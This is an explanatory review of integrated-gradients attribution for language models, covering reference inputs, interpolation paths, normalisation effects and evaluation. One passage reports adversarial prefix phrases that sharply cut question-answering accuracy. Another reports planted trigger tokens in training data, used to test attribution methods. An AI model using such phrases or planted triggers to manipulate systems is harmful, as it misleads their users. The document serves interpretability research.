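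Suzuki and colleagues also checked whether scores for the two parts of a layer combine into the scores for the whole layer. Across 1,700 sentences, the average distance between the combined scores and the whole-layer scores was 0.214 when they used the token's own vector as the reference for both the whole layer and its attention part, and 0.239 when they filled in the missing score on the attention side only. The first distance is lower partly because the token's own score is zero in both sets in that case. They warn against comparing these distances with the 0.769 they obtained with a zero reference for the whole layer, because the reference changes the scale of the distance.

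### The zero vector

The zero vector is a common reference input for text. Sundararajan and colleagues used it in 2017, and *Noiser* (2025) uses it for integrated gradients when comparing attribution methods on language models. But tokens don't normally have an embedding of zero, so the zero vector is just a point in the embedding space and doesn't represent a missing word.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates a related problem by comparing two image networks that give the same outputs, although one receives inputs shifted by a constant. In a simple version, f(x) = 2x + 1 gives 7 at x = 3. If every input rises by 10, the network g(u) = 2u − 19 gives the same output at u = 13. The slope is 2 in both cases, but gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero both rise from 6 to 26. If the reference shifts with the data, from 1 to 11, integrated gradients give 4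 both times.

The same thing can happen in a BERT classifier, which adds a word embedding and a position embedding for each token. Adding a fixed vector to every word embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding would leave all predictions unchanged. Integrated gradients on the word embeddings would change if the reference were zero, but not if it were the padding, mask or average embedding, which would shift by the same vector. Rescaling the dimensions, as in the earlier argument about units, leaves zero in place, but shifting the embeddings changes its position relative to the tokens.

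A zero reference has also given poor results on a generative language model. Liu and colleagues applied it to the prompt in which "Columbia" most influenced the prediction "liberal", scoring each token by the length of its integrated gradients vector. The early tokens scored so high that they obscured "Columbia". They attribute this to points near zero, which are unlike the training data but have large gradients that dominate the average. They conclude that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models. One reference and one worked example don't support so broad a conclusion, but their explanation is plausible. In an image classifier examined in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the output also rose mostly near the reference, where large gradients accumulated.

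### Padding, unknown words and averages

Padding tokens extend short texts to a common length so that a program can process the texts together. The program usually makes the model ignore this padding. If it did so throughout training, then training didn't determine how the model responds when it does read padding. The model reads padding when a developer places padding embeddings at ordinary positions.

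Older models often have a token for words outside their vocabulary. A model can learn to treat this token as evidence, so it is not necessarily neutral. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) studied a system that answers questions about tables by choosing a short program of operations. Given only a table and no question, the system still chose programs, and the paper used integrated gradients to trace these choices to words in the column names. The unknown-word token was among the ten words listed for six of the seven programs in the paper's main table. This is partly because the token is common, but the system evidently used it as information.

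GPT-style models usually have no mask token. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, a study of neurons inside language models, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the end-of-sequence token instead. They reason that it has no specific meaning because training uses it, like the mask, to replace random tokens. BERT's training does use the mask this way, but the end-of-sequence token ordinarily marks the boundary between texts. Placing it in the middle of a prompt could cause the model to treat everything before it as part of another document.

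The reference can also be a software default. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses Captum's default reference for integrated gradients and, for a related method that scores a layer inside the network, replaces every token's ID with 0. ID 0 is an exclamation mark in GPT-2 and the unknown-word token in Llama 2, so a developer who applies the same setting to both models is using two different references.

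The average of all the embeddings gives no token special status, and it moves with the embeddings if they all shift together. But it has no clear meaning for the model. The average of "hot" and "cold" may not be the embedding of a neutral word such as "lukewarm", and a plain average over the vocabulary gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the".

### What a near-zero output establishes

Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a reference whose output is near zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, used this advice to choose between mask and padding tokens. They measured a model's output on texts made entirely of one or the other:

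| Text made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For a single token, neither reference is close to zero. For 25 or more tokens, the mask reference is close to zero, but the padding reference stays well above it. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed the padding embedding, whereas the mask token is trained to stand in for any missing word and so does not favour any particular word.

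Integrated gradients scores add up to the model's output on the text minus its output on the reference, so they account for almost the whole output when the reference output is near zero. For example, if the output is 3 on a 100-token text, 0.07 on the mask reference and 1.12 on the padding reference, the scores add up to 2.93 with the mask reference and 1.88 with the padding reference.

But an output of zero doesn't establish that the model treats the reference as missing information, since a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot could also have an output of zero. Nor is zero always the right output when the model has no information about a text. If 70% of the reviews in its training data were positive, a well-calibrated classifier should then give a probability of 0.7, which is a logit of about 0.85. The output at the reference also doesn't show how the method will divide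 the total. In the x₁x₂ example, all three references had an output of exactly 0, but they gave x₁ scores of 1, ½ and 0.

Aghababaei and colleagues compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings directly, and their results favoured a different reference. They used one RoBERTa-based model, which rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit and achievement of goals. They ran it on tweets, film reviews and personal stories, with 300 steps per text. They then measured how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words, and how well it was preserved when they kept only those words.

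Aghababaei and colleagues compared zero, padding, mask and average embeddings as references. All four performed very similarly, but mask was consistently the worst on both tests, and the difference was statistically significant. The other three were about equally good. With the zero reference, the model's output was also closest to zero at almost all text lengths. With the padding and average references, the output was high for long texts. With mask, it stayed fairly constant but above the output with the zero reference. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore chose the zero reference.

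In the same study, the mask reference had the smallest completeness gap, meaning its scores came closest to the right total, but it was not the best at identifying words whose removal mattered.

Sinha Roy and Kundu's tests seem to support using a mask as the reference, since their method outperformed earlier ones on most measures. But they also changed the path, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the mask. They also tested the rankings by masking tokens, which may favour scores computed from a mask reference. A similar effect may occur with images. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a blurred image did particularly well as a reference when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Neither study of text used a generative language model, so they offer little guidance on choosing a reference for one.

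### A mask token with a trained meaning

The best argument for a mask reference comes from models trained on heavily masked text, such as masked diffusion models. For each training text, the program draws a noise level t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. The model learns to predict the original tokens.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the mask as the reference input for Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model. They argue that training turns the mask into a representation of "no information at this position". Autoregressive models, in their view, have no equivalent because they never learn to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. They also claim that the path from mask to token passes through states the model was trained on.

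Their argument is convincing for the replacement of individual tokens, which happens constantly in training. It is weaker for a text in which every token is a mask. With one noise level for the entire text, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that all n tokens are masked is

∫₀¹ tⁿ dt = 1/(n + 1)

which is about 1% for 100 tokens. Steerling's training divides the text into blocks and draws a separate noise level for each. Two blocks of 50 tokens are both fully masked only once in 51² = 2,601 draws. The model still sees many texts with a large proportion of masks, so a fully masked text is much less foreign to it than to most other models.

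The claim about the path goes too far. Training replaces whole tokens, so the model never receives a vector halfway between the mask and "Columbia". Its training data constrain the output only where each position holds either a real token or a mask. To see why this matters, let a and b each go from 0 for a mask to 1 for the real token, and compare

F₁ = ab

F₂ = a²b

F₁ and F₂ agree on all four combinations of masks and tokens, so masked training texts cannot be used to tell them apart. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give ½ and ½ for F₁ but ⅔ and ⅓ for F₂. This difference comes from how the functions behave on inputs that did not occur in training.

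This problem disappears if only one token changes along the path and the others stay fixed. By completeness, that token's score then equals the output on the full text minus the output with the token masked. Both texts are of a kind familiar to the model, and its behaviour at the points between them doesn't affect the exact score. In the example, either token alone scores 1 for both functions. A developer can get the same number from two forward passes without computing any gradients.

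Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as this difference, and their formula moves one token's embedding from the mask to its actual value. If the other tokens keep their actual values, the formula computes this difference, apart from numerical error. If all tokens move together, the result may be different, as in the earlier model where either of two words is enough.

The same justification applies less strongly to BERT's mask. BERT's original pretraining selects only 15% of the tokens for prediction, and fine-tuning on a task such as sentiment usually involves no masks. A text of 100 masks is therefore unlike the data a BERT sentiment classifier was trained on, even if the classifier's output for it happens to be near zero. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that includes masks in fine-tuning, so that masked texts can resemble the classifier's training data.

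Autoregressive models mostly lack a trained way to represent missing text. Their training texts begin at different points, so a prompt with its start cut off resembles what they were trained on. But this does not provide an embedding to replace a word in the middle.

### Samples of real texts

Instead of looking for one neutral input, a developer can compare the text with many real ones. Expected gradients do this by averaging integrated gradients over references x′ drawn from a distribution D:

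EG_i = E[(x_i − x_i′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

The average is over both x′ and α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. GradientSHAP, described earlier, estimates this average.

Averaging scores over several references solves the blood sugar problem. Suppose the predicted risk falls steadily from 1 at a level of 0 to 0 at a level of 70, and stays at 0 above that. For a patient at 0, a reference of 0 gives blood sugar a score of 0. References of 80, 100 and 120 each give it a score of 1, so their average is also 1. A single reference drawn at random might match the patient's value, but the references in a large, varied sample are unlikely to all match it.

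The scores now depend on the sample of reference reviews. If a review has an output of 2 and the reviews in the sample have an average output of −2, its scores add up to 4. With a sample of equally positive reviews, they add up to 0. Both totals are valid because the first comes from comparing the review with negative reviews and the second from comparing it with positive ones. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* observes that drawing references from a distribution means choosing a distribution instead of an input. It also reports slower convergence than with a single reference for the same number of gradient computations.

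In the tests by Aghababaei and colleagues, GradientSHAP did worse than integrated gradients from zero, but it took about a tenth of the time (0.047 seconds per text compared with 0.454). This suggests that it computed far fewer gradients, so sampling error may explain some of its worse performance.

With text, the references are also hard to align with the prompt. Expected gradients compare the fifth token of a prompt with the fifth token of each reference, even if one is a noun and the other a comma. Texts of different lengths also need padding or cutting. If the prompt and references share a template, a formatting token at the same position in all of them scores exactly zero, but a small difference in length can shift the token out of alignment and give it a nonzero score.

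Achara and colleagues used two notions of absence in one study of medical questions. To score tokens, they compared each prompt with real training prompts, 256 for the smaller model and three collections of 1,024 for the larger one. They then checked the ranking by setting the highest-scoring token's embedding to zero and comparing the effect with the average for 20 randomly chosen tokens. They considered only tokens from the question or answer options that contained a letter or digit. A word could distinguish a question from other questions and still have little effect when its embedding is set to zero, so failing this check would not prove that the original scores were wrong.

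*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the main other references that researchers working on images tried before turning to real samples. A blurred copy of the image hides detail but favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. The image farthest from the original in pixel values avoids matching pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so cannot represent missing information. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. In tests on 1,000 images, references from the training data and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives when the experimenters removed the top-ranked pixels. The article still does not name a best reference.

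### Emptying only the question

A reference can also keep part of the actual input. Mudrakarta and colleagues studied how much a system that answers questions about images relied on the words of the question. Their reference kept the image and replaced every word of the question with padding, so the image received no credit and the scores measured what the question added to it.

Without the question, the system still answered about 27% of questions correctly from the image alone, which is 44.3% of its original accuracy of 61.1%. Mudrakarta and colleagues excluded cases in which the system's top answer stayed the same without the question, because they considered the scores uninformative there. This cautious rule can discard useful cases. Adding the question might raise the probability of the same answer from 0.4 to 0.9, and two words can have large scores of opposite sign even if the total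 is zero.

Words such as "there", "what" and "how" often had high scores, while informative nouns often had low ones. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this pattern by deleting all words except those that most often scored highest. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its accuracy. They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually scored low, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

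They then built attacks from generic words with high scores. Adding a phrase such as "in not many words" to the start of a question should not change the answer, but it reduced accuracy much more than similar phrases made of low-scoring words did:

| Phrase added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
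| All three attacks combined | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| All three comparison phrases combined | 46.9% |

For the system that answers questions about tables, the reference input kept the table, left the question empty and set to zero a separate input that links question words to columns. Four attack phrases, added before or after the question, together reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while comparison phrases reduced it only to 27.1%. Deleting words with little content, such as "at" and "the", lowered accuracy to 28.5%, so the system relied on some words that a person would ignore.

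These attacks are better evidence than highlighted words that look convincing, because they tested predictions about how the systems would behave on new inputs. The comparison phrases also make it unlikely that just any added text would have done as much damage. The attacks do not show that padding was the best reference, since Mudrakarta and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with another one. The design is still useful for language models, because a developer who wants to explain the effect of a user's question can keep the prompt's instructions and formatting in the reference and change only the question.

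### Editing the text

Using an edited copy of the input as the reference narrows the comparison further. To find out why a classifier reacts to "terrific" in a review, a developer can use the same review with "terrific" replaced by "adequate" as the reference. Both inputs are ordinary texts, and every unchanged word scores zero because it matches the reference, even if it is important to the classifier's output.

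If the edit changes one token, two forward passes are again enough. Integration is useful when the edit changes several tokens and the developer wants to divide the difference in output among them. The tokens of the two texts must then line up, but a tokenizer may encode one word as a single token and its replacement as three.

Editing the text can also show that there is little change in output to explain. When Mudrakarta and colleagues asked an image system how symmetrical some white bricks were, it answered "very", and it gave the same answer when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical". A developer can combine an edited text with a foil, which is an alternative output, for instance by asking how the change from "symmetrical" to "spherical" affects the difference between the logits of "very" and "not".

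## The path: passing through points that correspond to no text

Even if the reference and the input are both ordinary texts, the points between them are not. The vector halfway between the embeddings of "adequate" and "terrific" almost certainly belongs to no token, yet integrated gradients weight the model's gradient there as heavily as the gradient at either end. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that a model trained on real embeddings may have misleading gradients at such points. They measured the average distance from points on the path to the nearest vocabulary embedding, which would be zero for a path made only of real embeddings. For sentences from SST2, a collection of film-review sentences, it was 0.302 for a BERT classifier, 0.344 for DistilBERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa.

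The standard method also moves all tokens at once. Halfway along the path, every word of a 20-word review is halfway to its reference value, so the input contains no intact word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, considers this the more serious problem because the combined points may form a sentence with an unclear or very different meaning.

### Large gradients near a zero reference

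Liu and colleagues investigated why integrated gradients from a zero reference favoured the early tokens in their "Columbia" example. The model was LLaMA-3.2 1B, and the path had 20 points. They plotted each token's gradient norm at several fractions α of the way from the reference to the text:

| Point on the path | Tokens with the largest gradient norms |
|---|---|
| Near the reference (α about 0.01) | The earliest tokens, with a roughly exponential decline along the prompt |
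| Intermediate points | Often function words such as "and" |
| The actual text (α = 1) | The same as for the local gradient, which picks out "Columbia" |

The gradients near the reference were also large, so they dominated the average. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention sinks. They did not check whether the pattern weakens in a model without sinks or otherwise test this explanation, and the plots come from a single prompt.

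### How normalisation can inflate the gradients

Normalisation layers may contribute to the size of these gradients. The argument below is derived from the formula for such a layer, and Liu and colleagues do not report it.

Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's vector to a standard size. A simplified version of this step is g(x) = x/‖x‖, which ignores the scale of its input, so g(αx) = g(x) for any positive α. Let f be an output that depends on x only through g. Then f(αx) = f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

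∇f(αx) = ∇f(x)/α

and differentiating with respect to α gives

x · ∇f(αx) = 0

The gradient therefore grows as 1/α towards the zero reference, and it is always perpendicular to x. Take x = (3, 4) and let f be the first component of g(x), which is 0.6 at every point on the path:

| α | Gradient | Dot product with x | Elementwise product with x | Length of that product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.128, −0.096) | 0 | (0.384, −0.384) | 0.54 |
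| 0.25 | (0.512, −0.384) | 0 | (1.536, −1.536) | 2.17 |
| 0.05 | (2.56, −1.92) | 0 | (7.68, −7.68) | 10.86 |

The usual score for a token adds up its dimensions' scores, so the two components cancel. Liu and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of dimension scores, which keeps both components and grows with 1/α. In their benchmark, the 20 points run from 0.05 to 1 in equal steps. The average of 1/α over these points is 3.6, and the five points closest to the reference account for 63% of it. With 500 points the average rises to 6.8, and in this simplified model a score based on length never converges, however many steps are added.

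Published analyses confirm both properties. *Observable Propagation* derives the gradient of LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer that also subtracts the mean: *Observable Propagation* (2023) finds that its size is inversely proportional to the length of the input, and the formula contains a projection that removes the part of the gradient along the centred input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out the consequence for gradient × input. Real layers add a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, to avoid division by zero. If V is the variance of the layer's input, the gradient × input scores on the two sides of the layer satisfy

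sum at the input = ε/(ε + V) × sum at the output

With V = 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through the layer.

Signed scores can therefore fail too. At the point αx the variance is α²V, so the fraction that gets through is 0.4% at α = 0.05 but 91% at α = 0.001. Nearly all of the layer's effect appears in a tiny interval next to the reference. With the same ε added to the squared length, the output in the (3, 4) example rises from 0 at the reference to 0.59995 at α = 0.05. A 20-point sum misses this rise and totals about 0.0001 instead of 0.6. The completeness check would expose the error in the signed scores, but lengths have no such check because they do not add up to a change in output.

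Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that gradient × input through LayerNorm approaches zero as ε does. Both they and Ali and colleagues propose correcting this by treating the denominator as a constant when computing gradients. In the example, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0), and its dot product with (3, 4) is 0.6, the whole output. But the layer's real slope in the first dimension is 0.128, not 0.2, so the corrected gradient no longer measures how the output responds to a small change. It can also depend on which parts of a formula a programmer treats as constant, which could violate implementation invariance.

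Mehri and colleagues' evidence for the correction comes from image transformers. In a test that deleted the highest-ranked parts of an image first, integrated gradients with 50 steps averaged 36.6 across four datasets, while gradient × input averaged 37.0 and a random ranking 26.9. Correcting gradient × input raised its score only to 38.1. The correction helped more with a method that also collects scores from the network's inner layers and bias terms, raising its score from 48.1 to 62.8. Integration did not make up for the distorted gradients in these models, but language models may behave differently.

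The 1/α growth applies only to routes through the first normalisation layer, and later layers can strengthen or weaken it. Residual connections carry each token's vector around a block of layers and add it to the block's output, so the next normalisation layer receives αx plus a vector that does not shrink with α. The model as a whole therefore depends on scale. Anyone with access to the model could test how much the 1/α growth matters by scoring the "Columbia" prompt with both the dot product and the length.

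The derivation also doesn't explain why the early tokens score highest, since the factor 1/α is the same for every token. Attention sinks are one possible cause, but plain averaging could produce a similar pattern without any learned preference for the first tokens. Very close to the zero reference, ε dominates the denominator, so the normalised vectors shrink too. In a model like LLaMA, attention then spreads almost evenly over each token and its predecessors. If we ignore residual connections, two such layers give the tokens of a four-token prompt weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 at the last position. The first token gets the most weight because every later token averages it in.

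### Discretized integrated gradients: staying near words

Sanyal and Ren's remedy is to bend each word's path so that it passes close to real words. Their reference is the padding token, and the algorithm works backwards from the actual word:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Keep each dimension of the anchor that lies between the original word's value and the padding value. Replace every other dimension with a value one small step from the original word towards padding.
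4. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.

Each dimension's score is the sum, over all steps, of its gradient times the distance it moves in that step. One rule for choosing the anchor picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3, and the other picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range.

Suppose the word is at (4, 1), padding is at (0, 0), the path has four steps and the anchor is at (2, 2). The anchor's first coordinate is between 0 and 4, so it stays the same. Its second coordinate is outside the range from 0 to 1, so it becomes 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The new point, (2, 0.75), is 1.25 away from the anchor and is not a word. On SST2, the method reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.302 to 0.173 for BERT and from 0.669 to 0.439 for RoBERTa. The path therefore still consists mostly of points that no text can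 produce.

Sanyal and Ren say that the adjustment in step 3 is necessary because the sum can approximate the integral only if no dimension reverses direction. Enguehard points out that a more general integral allows reversals, but avoiding them still makes sense because the earlier path that doubled back around a square gave a negative score to an input that never lowered the output.

Sanyal and Ren compared the methods using three tests on three classifiers and three film-review datasets. The main test, log-odds, replaces the top-scoring 20% of words with padding and records the change in the log-probability of the predicted class, so a more negative score is better. On SST2 with DistilBERT, the straight line scored −0.950 and the better of the two bent paths −1.259. The better bent path scored better than the straight line in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception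 was RoBERTa on IMDB, a set of longer reviews, where the straight line scored −0.733 and the better bent path −0.683. People who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred the bent path, though their rankings measure how plausible the explanations seem to people.

It is less clear that closeness to words explains the gains. The correlation between log-odds and distance to the nearest word averaged only 0.32, and Sanyal and Ren do not claim that one causes the other. When they chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DistilBERT scored −0.834 on IMDB, compared with −0.446 for the straight line and −0.878 for the best version of their method. A random anchor has no particular relation to the word being explained, so passing through words of similar meaning accounts for little of the improvement on that dataset.

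The bent path also makes the numerical error harder to control. On a straight line, adding steps brings the sum of the scores closer to the true change in output, but with this method it also changes and lengthens the path, and the difference between the two values (the completeness gap) grew. Sanyal and Ren reduce the gap by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this lowered it from 4.9% to 1.9% for DistilBERT on SST2, but the log-odds score worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

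### Sequential integrated gradients: one word at a time

Enguehard keeps the path straight but changes only one word at a time, so each sentence on the path has at most one unnatural word. To score a word, the method replaces it with the mask token and integrates from this masked sentence to the original. It repeats this for every word, then divides all the scores by a common factor.

Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's tests with padding and with mask as the reference. These are the log-odds scores on SST2:

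| Model | Reference | Straight line, all words | Discretized | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | −0.954 | −1.222 | −1.993 |
| DistilBERT | Mask | −1.96 | −1.69 | −2.02 |
| RoBERTa | Padding | −0.726 | −0.812 | −1.346 |
| RoBERTa | Mask | −1.44 | −0.824 | −1.62 |
| BERT | Padding | −0.658 | −0.879 | −1.30 |
| BERT | Mask | −0.981 | −0.777 | −1.19 |

The discretized path beats the straight line on all three models when the reference is padding, but loses on all three when it is mask. Switching from padding to mask roughly doubled the straight line's score on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a larger gain than the discretized path gave. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought, which is fair for these classifiers. The mask's advantage may not be general, since it was the worst of four references in the earlier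 tests on a model that rates agency.

The sequential method has the best score in every row, and it usually scored best on the other datasets too. One of the few exceptions was DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of reviews, where the straight line with a mask reference did slightly better (−0.540 against −0.533).

These results need a different interpretation from Enguehard's. Only one word moves along each path, so regardless of the interpolated points, its exact score before the final division is the single-word ablation score, which is the change in the model's output when only that word is masked. For a 25-word sentence, about the average in SST2, the method with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and backward passes to approximate numbers that 26 forward passes give exactly. The final division does not change the ranking of the words. Enguehard did not test single-word ablation, but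 because the method approximates it, the tables effectively show that masking words one at a time predicts the effect of removing several words better than integrated gradients does. This is useful, but it doesn't show that better interpolation produces better explanations.

The method is slow. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews on a single NVIDIA T4 graphics card took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa. Using fewer steps shortens the run, and with 10 steps per word on BERT the method still scored −1.14 on SST2, better than the −0.999 of ordinary integrated gradients with 250 steps.

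The method also does not satisfy completeness over the whole text. On SST2 with BERT, the sum of the scores differed from the total change in output by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients with the same number of steps. As with the two-word models, the effects of removing words one at a time need not add up to the total, so a developer cannot read these scores as shares of the prediction.

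Enguehard says the method also breaks symmetry, but the proposed counterexample, a model with F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₂, x₁), does not support the claim. When both words are the same word w, their scores are F(w, w) − F(mask, w) and F(w, w) − F(w, mask), which are equal because the model is symmetric.

### Uniform discretized integrated gradients: a bent path on a short leash

In December 2024, Sinha Roy and Kundu proposed uniform discretized integrated gradients (UDIG), another method that uses bent paths. In Sanyal and Ren's algorithm, each anchor is a neighbour of the previous one, so the path can stray far from both the word and the reference. UDIG instead starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line from the mask token to the word. It searches for words near each point, chooses one as an anchor by one of Sanyal and Ren's two rules and adjusts it as they do. The path then joins the adjusted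 anchors, and all the words still move along their paths together.

On SST2, UDIG scored −1.653 for DistilBERT and −1.024 for BERT on the log-odds test. Sinha Roy and Kundu compare these scores with −0.950 and −0.670 for ordinary integrated gradients. Those two figures match the ones Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding reference, so the comparison seems to change both the path and the reference. Enguehard's results for the straight line with a mask reference, −1.96 and −0.981, are a better comparison. UDIG does worse than these on DistilBERT and slightly better on BERT. Comparing results between papers is risky, but Enguehard's padding results for the straight line (−0.954 and −0.658) are close to Sanyal and Ren's, which suggests similar set-ups. Most of UDIG's apparent advantage on SST2 probably comes from the mask reference.

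Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested a BERT model that finds the answer to a question within a passage. Removing the top-ranked half of the tokens lowered the output for the answer's first token by 0.742 with UDIG, 0.732 with the straight line and 0.724 with the discretized path. These differences are small, and the older discretized path did worse than the straight line.

With 30 steps, UDIG takes six times as long as ordinary integrated gradients because it searches the vocabulary around every point. With 10 steps, it takes as long as integrated gradients with 60 steps along a straight line, and it still had the better log-odds score on Rotten Tomatoes with BERT (−1.128 against −0.936).

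UDIG, like any path method, is complete in theory, but its median completeness gap was 15% to 31%, depending on the model and dataset. That is far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. Sinha Roy and Kundu report even larger gaps for the discretized path, including 33% for DistilBERT on SST2. Sanyal and Ren give 3.7% for a version with the same log-odds score of −1.229, so the two papers may calculate the percentage differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is unsafe to treat UDIG's scores as parts of a total without first measuring the gap.

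### Does a path have to be readable?

Defenders of the straight line can reply that the path serves only to divide up the difference between two outputs, so the points in between don't need to be sentences. Sanyal and Ren themselves note that implementation invariance, linearity and completeness hold for path methods in general, whatever words the path passes near.

This reply is correct about the total, which depends only on the path's two endpoints. It is also correct about individual scores in two cases. If only one token changes, that token receives the whole difference on any path. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each token, each token's score is the change in its own function on any path.

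The reply fails when tokens interact and the developer wants to know about the model's behaviour on text. The earlier comparison of ab with a²b showed that two models can agree on every combination of masks and real tokens and still have different scores. The difference can be much larger than in that example. Consider

F = ab + c × a(1 − a)b

where c = 0 gives ab and c = −1 gives a²b. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the scores are ½ − c/6 for a and ½ + c/6 for b. With c = 6 they are −½ and 1½, although the outputs for all combinations of masks and real tokens are the same as with c = 0.

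Large values of c may be rare in practice, since trained networks often vary smoothly. But the "Columbia" plots suggest that behaviour between the endpoints can overwhelm the scores of a real language model, at least with a zero reference. The accounting defence does not apply to that example either, because the lengths that Liu and colleagues report are not shares of a total.

A developer who wants both completeness and readable inputs can apply the Shapley–Shubik method to whole words, starting from a fully masked sentence and restoring one word at a time. The model then processes only real tokens and masks, so the scores no longer depend on vectors it could never receive. Texts with many masks may still be unlike anything in a classifier's training data. For 25 words, averaging over 20 random orders instead of all possible ones takes about 480 forward passes, fewer than the 500 forward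 and backward passes of a 500-step integral.

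## Which scores predict the effect of removing tokens

The choice of reference or path determines what the scores mean, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the top-scoring tokens. Researchers mainly test this by planting a clue in the training data and checking whether a scoring method finds it, or by removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the output falls. The best scoring method depends on the model, what replaces the removed tokens, and the rule for reducing a vector to one score.

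### Planted clues in BERT and LSTM classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted clues in 2021, using BERT and an LSTM. Both are much smaller than current language models, so the results are now less useful as a guide to methods than as an example of a test with a known answer. The texts were short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In each dataset they planted one of three rules, using tokens that did not occur in the original texts:

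| Rule | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a third special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the one that comes first gives the class |

To plant a rule, they copied some of the texts, inserted the special tokens at random positions in the copies and set the labels to follow the rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the last two rules, they also inserted one of the tokens on its own into ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged, so that a special token alone did not mark a text as artificial.

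They then checked that the models had learned the rules by testing them on texts whose labels all followed the rule. The models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label.

A method's precision is the share of its top-ranked positions that hold planted tokens, counting the top one position for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The table shows the average over the three datasets. Integrated gradients used 100 steps, with the logit as the target. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on partly masked copies of a text, used 3,000 copies.

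| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, padding reference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
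| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) reference | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm found nearly every planted token in BERT but was the weakest method in the table on the LSTM. Its precision of about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token rules suggests that it usually found one of the two tokens. On full film reviews with the ordered-pair rule, a developer would have to read to about the 50th token in the LSTM's ranking to find both, but only to the second in BERT's. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

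On the LSTM, gradient × input found every planted token under the single-token rule, but its precision fell to 0.35 on full film reviews under the harder token-in-context rule. The method of reducing each token's gradient to one number mattered just as much. Taking the mean of BERT's gradient over its dimensions, instead of the norm, lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero reference had exactly the same precision as gradient × input for all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Normalisation may explain this, though Bastings and colleagues did not test that explanation. BERT normalises each token's vector before the first layer, which cancels almost all the effect of scaling the whole vector. If the path only scales that vector, both methods' signed scores are small remainders that grow by nearly the same factor for every token as the path approaches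 zero, so the ranking stays the same. A path from the mask embedding also changes the vector's direction, and precision was higher with that reference.

The choice of target also affected integrated gradients. With the mask reference on BERT, average precision over the nine combinations was 0.65 for the logit and 0.43 for the probability. The target made no difference for gradient × input or the gradient norm, as expected for methods that use the gradient at only one point.

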